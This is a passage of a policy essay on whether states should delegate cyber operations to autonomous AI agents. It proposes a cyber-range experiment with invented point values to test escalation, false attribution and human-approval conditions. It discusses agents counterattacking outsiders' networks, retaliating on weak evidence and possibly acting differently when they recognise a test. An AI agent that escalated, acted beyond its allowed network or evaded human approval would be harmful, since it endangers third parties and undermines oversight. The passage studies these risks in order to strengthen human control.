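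The 2026 debate relies more on competition between states than on contest results. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that the United States promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to use AI agents for "network defense and disruption". *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) predicts that the side that waits for human approval will lose, but bases this on drones and electronic warfare in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* describes human review as both a safeguard and a structural disadvantage. It considers delegation easier to accept in cyber operations than in lethal ones because fewer lives are directly at stake, though Work's airplane is a reason to doubt that cyber and lethal operations are always separate.

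Policy papers that cite a contest directly tend to do so for a more modest purpose. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* cites the AI Cyber Challenge as an example of defensive research that governments should fund. CSET and CETaS recommend more prize competitions to improve simulators and agents and to train people. The contest results support these proposals much better than they support a change in military authority.

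The argument for delegation also does not distinguish repairing or isolating one's own machines from counterattacking. Repair and isolation mostly put one's own services at risk, while a counterattack enters someone else's network, which may belong to an innocent third party because attackers often work through computers they have taken over. CSET and CETaS exclude action beyond the defended network from their definition of autonomous cyber defence. Every contest in which machines attacked each other had consenting participants, so none tested a counterattack on an outsider's machine.

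Some decisions in a conflict allow time for thought. According to Bao and colleagues, analysts at the US National Security Agency consider each unknown flaw by hand before the agency decides whether to disclose it. They weigh the risk of leaving it open and the chance that someone else will find or exploit it.

Preparation, such as the early password changes on the company range, may reduce the need for fast decisions. People can approve that kind of work in advance without giving machines any authority to retaliate. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* similarly recommends first patching the flaws that advanced AI models reveal, then deploying automated defences that keep looking for new ones.

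States can also decide in advance on a narrow action and leave only its execution to a machine. Scharre gives the example of the FBI's takedown of Coreflood, a network of hijacked computers. The FBI redirected infected computers to servers under friendly control, which automatically sent them a command to stop. People had chosen the target and the response, and automation made it possible to carry out that response on so many computers.

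Human approval does not guarantee control. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although people were involved in both decisions. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare*, Scharre partly blames automation that left the operators without a proper understanding of the system. An operator who approves every request adds little except delay. The value of approval therefore depends on what the operator knows and how often they refuse, and none of the contests measured either.

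### An experiment that would test escalation

A cyber range could supply much of the missing evidence. The following design is an illustration, with invented point values.

Three organisations each own a network and write their own agent's instructions, which they keep secret from the other two. Each wins prize money based on its own score, so their interests are separate. The organisers run a fourth attacker, which sometimes makes its attacks look like the work of one of the owners. A simulated hospital belongs to none of them but depends on services that all three provide.

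| Event | Effect on the owner that acts | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's users can work for an hour | +10 | None |
| Attack on a rival's main network succeeds | +2 | Rival loses 4 |
| Owner widens the conflict to a rival's public services | −5 | Rival loses 20, hospital loses 10 |
| Two owners agree to stand down | 0 | Both promise to stop, but either can break the promise |

Widening the conflict always lowers the owner's score at first, and it can benefit the owner only if it makes the rival stop. The agents can send messages, so they can threaten, deny responsibility or propose a truce.

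The session should end at a random time. Suppose each hour has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, so that on average nine more hours remain. If two owners successfully attack each other once an hour, each gains 2 points and loses 4, for a net loss of 2 points an hour. An owner that attacks first gains 2 points at once, but if its rival then replies in kind for the rest of the session, the owner can expect to lose 2 × 9 = 18 points. Peace is therefore better for both, and a conflict that breaks out anyway needs another explanation, such as a mistaken accusation.

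The organisers would vary the quality of the evidence about who attacked. Suppose that retaliating against the real attacker prevents three further attacks and saves 12 points, while retaliating against an innocent owner starts a conflict that loses 28. If *c* is the probability that the evidence names the right owner, retaliation is worthwhile on average only when

12*c* > 28(1 − *c*), or *c* > 0.7

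The evidence would be right 50 percent of the time in half the sessions and 90 percent of the time in the other half. An agent that retaliates equally often in both halves is ignoring the uncertainty.

Human approval would be the other varied condition, with four versions:

- The agent acts without approval.
- A person must approve any widening of the conflict.
- A person must approve every action outside the owner's network.
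- The agent acts outside its network after two minutes unless a person stops it.

The organisers would record how long each decision took, what the person had seen, and how often the person refused. They would also run each starting position twice, once with a false accusation planted early and once without. If the conflict widens equally often in both, the accusation did not cause it. This comparison would help distinguish a real reaction from the behaviour of two agents that happen to follow aggressive plans, which nobody could do for the 2016 duel.

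The experiment would need many more sessions than most range studies have run. If the conflict widened in 40 percent of sessions without approval and 20 percent with it, researchers would need about 82 sessions per condition for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Four approval conditions would need about 330 sessions. By comparison, there were 23 Hack The Box matches, and the largest set of range exercises with two active sides had 20 runs. Researchers can run 330 sessions on automated ranges, since one study has already tested 1,782 defences against a repeated attack.

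The most useful test would compare sessions that require human approval only for widening the conflict with sessions that require it for every outside action. If the conflict stayed narrow in both but losses were larger when every outside action needed approval, states would have some reason to delegate smaller responses and leave the decision to widen the conflict to people. If agents acting without approval lost at least as much as supervised ones, the claim that states must delegate would be much weaker.

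Such an experiment would still have a referee in one respect, because an independent team would have to keep the range isolated and be able to shut everything down. The agents might behave differently if they recognised the exercise as a test. Prize money is also a weak substitute for a government's fear of looking defenceless. Repeating the sessions with different point values and models would show how much the results depended on the organisers' choices.
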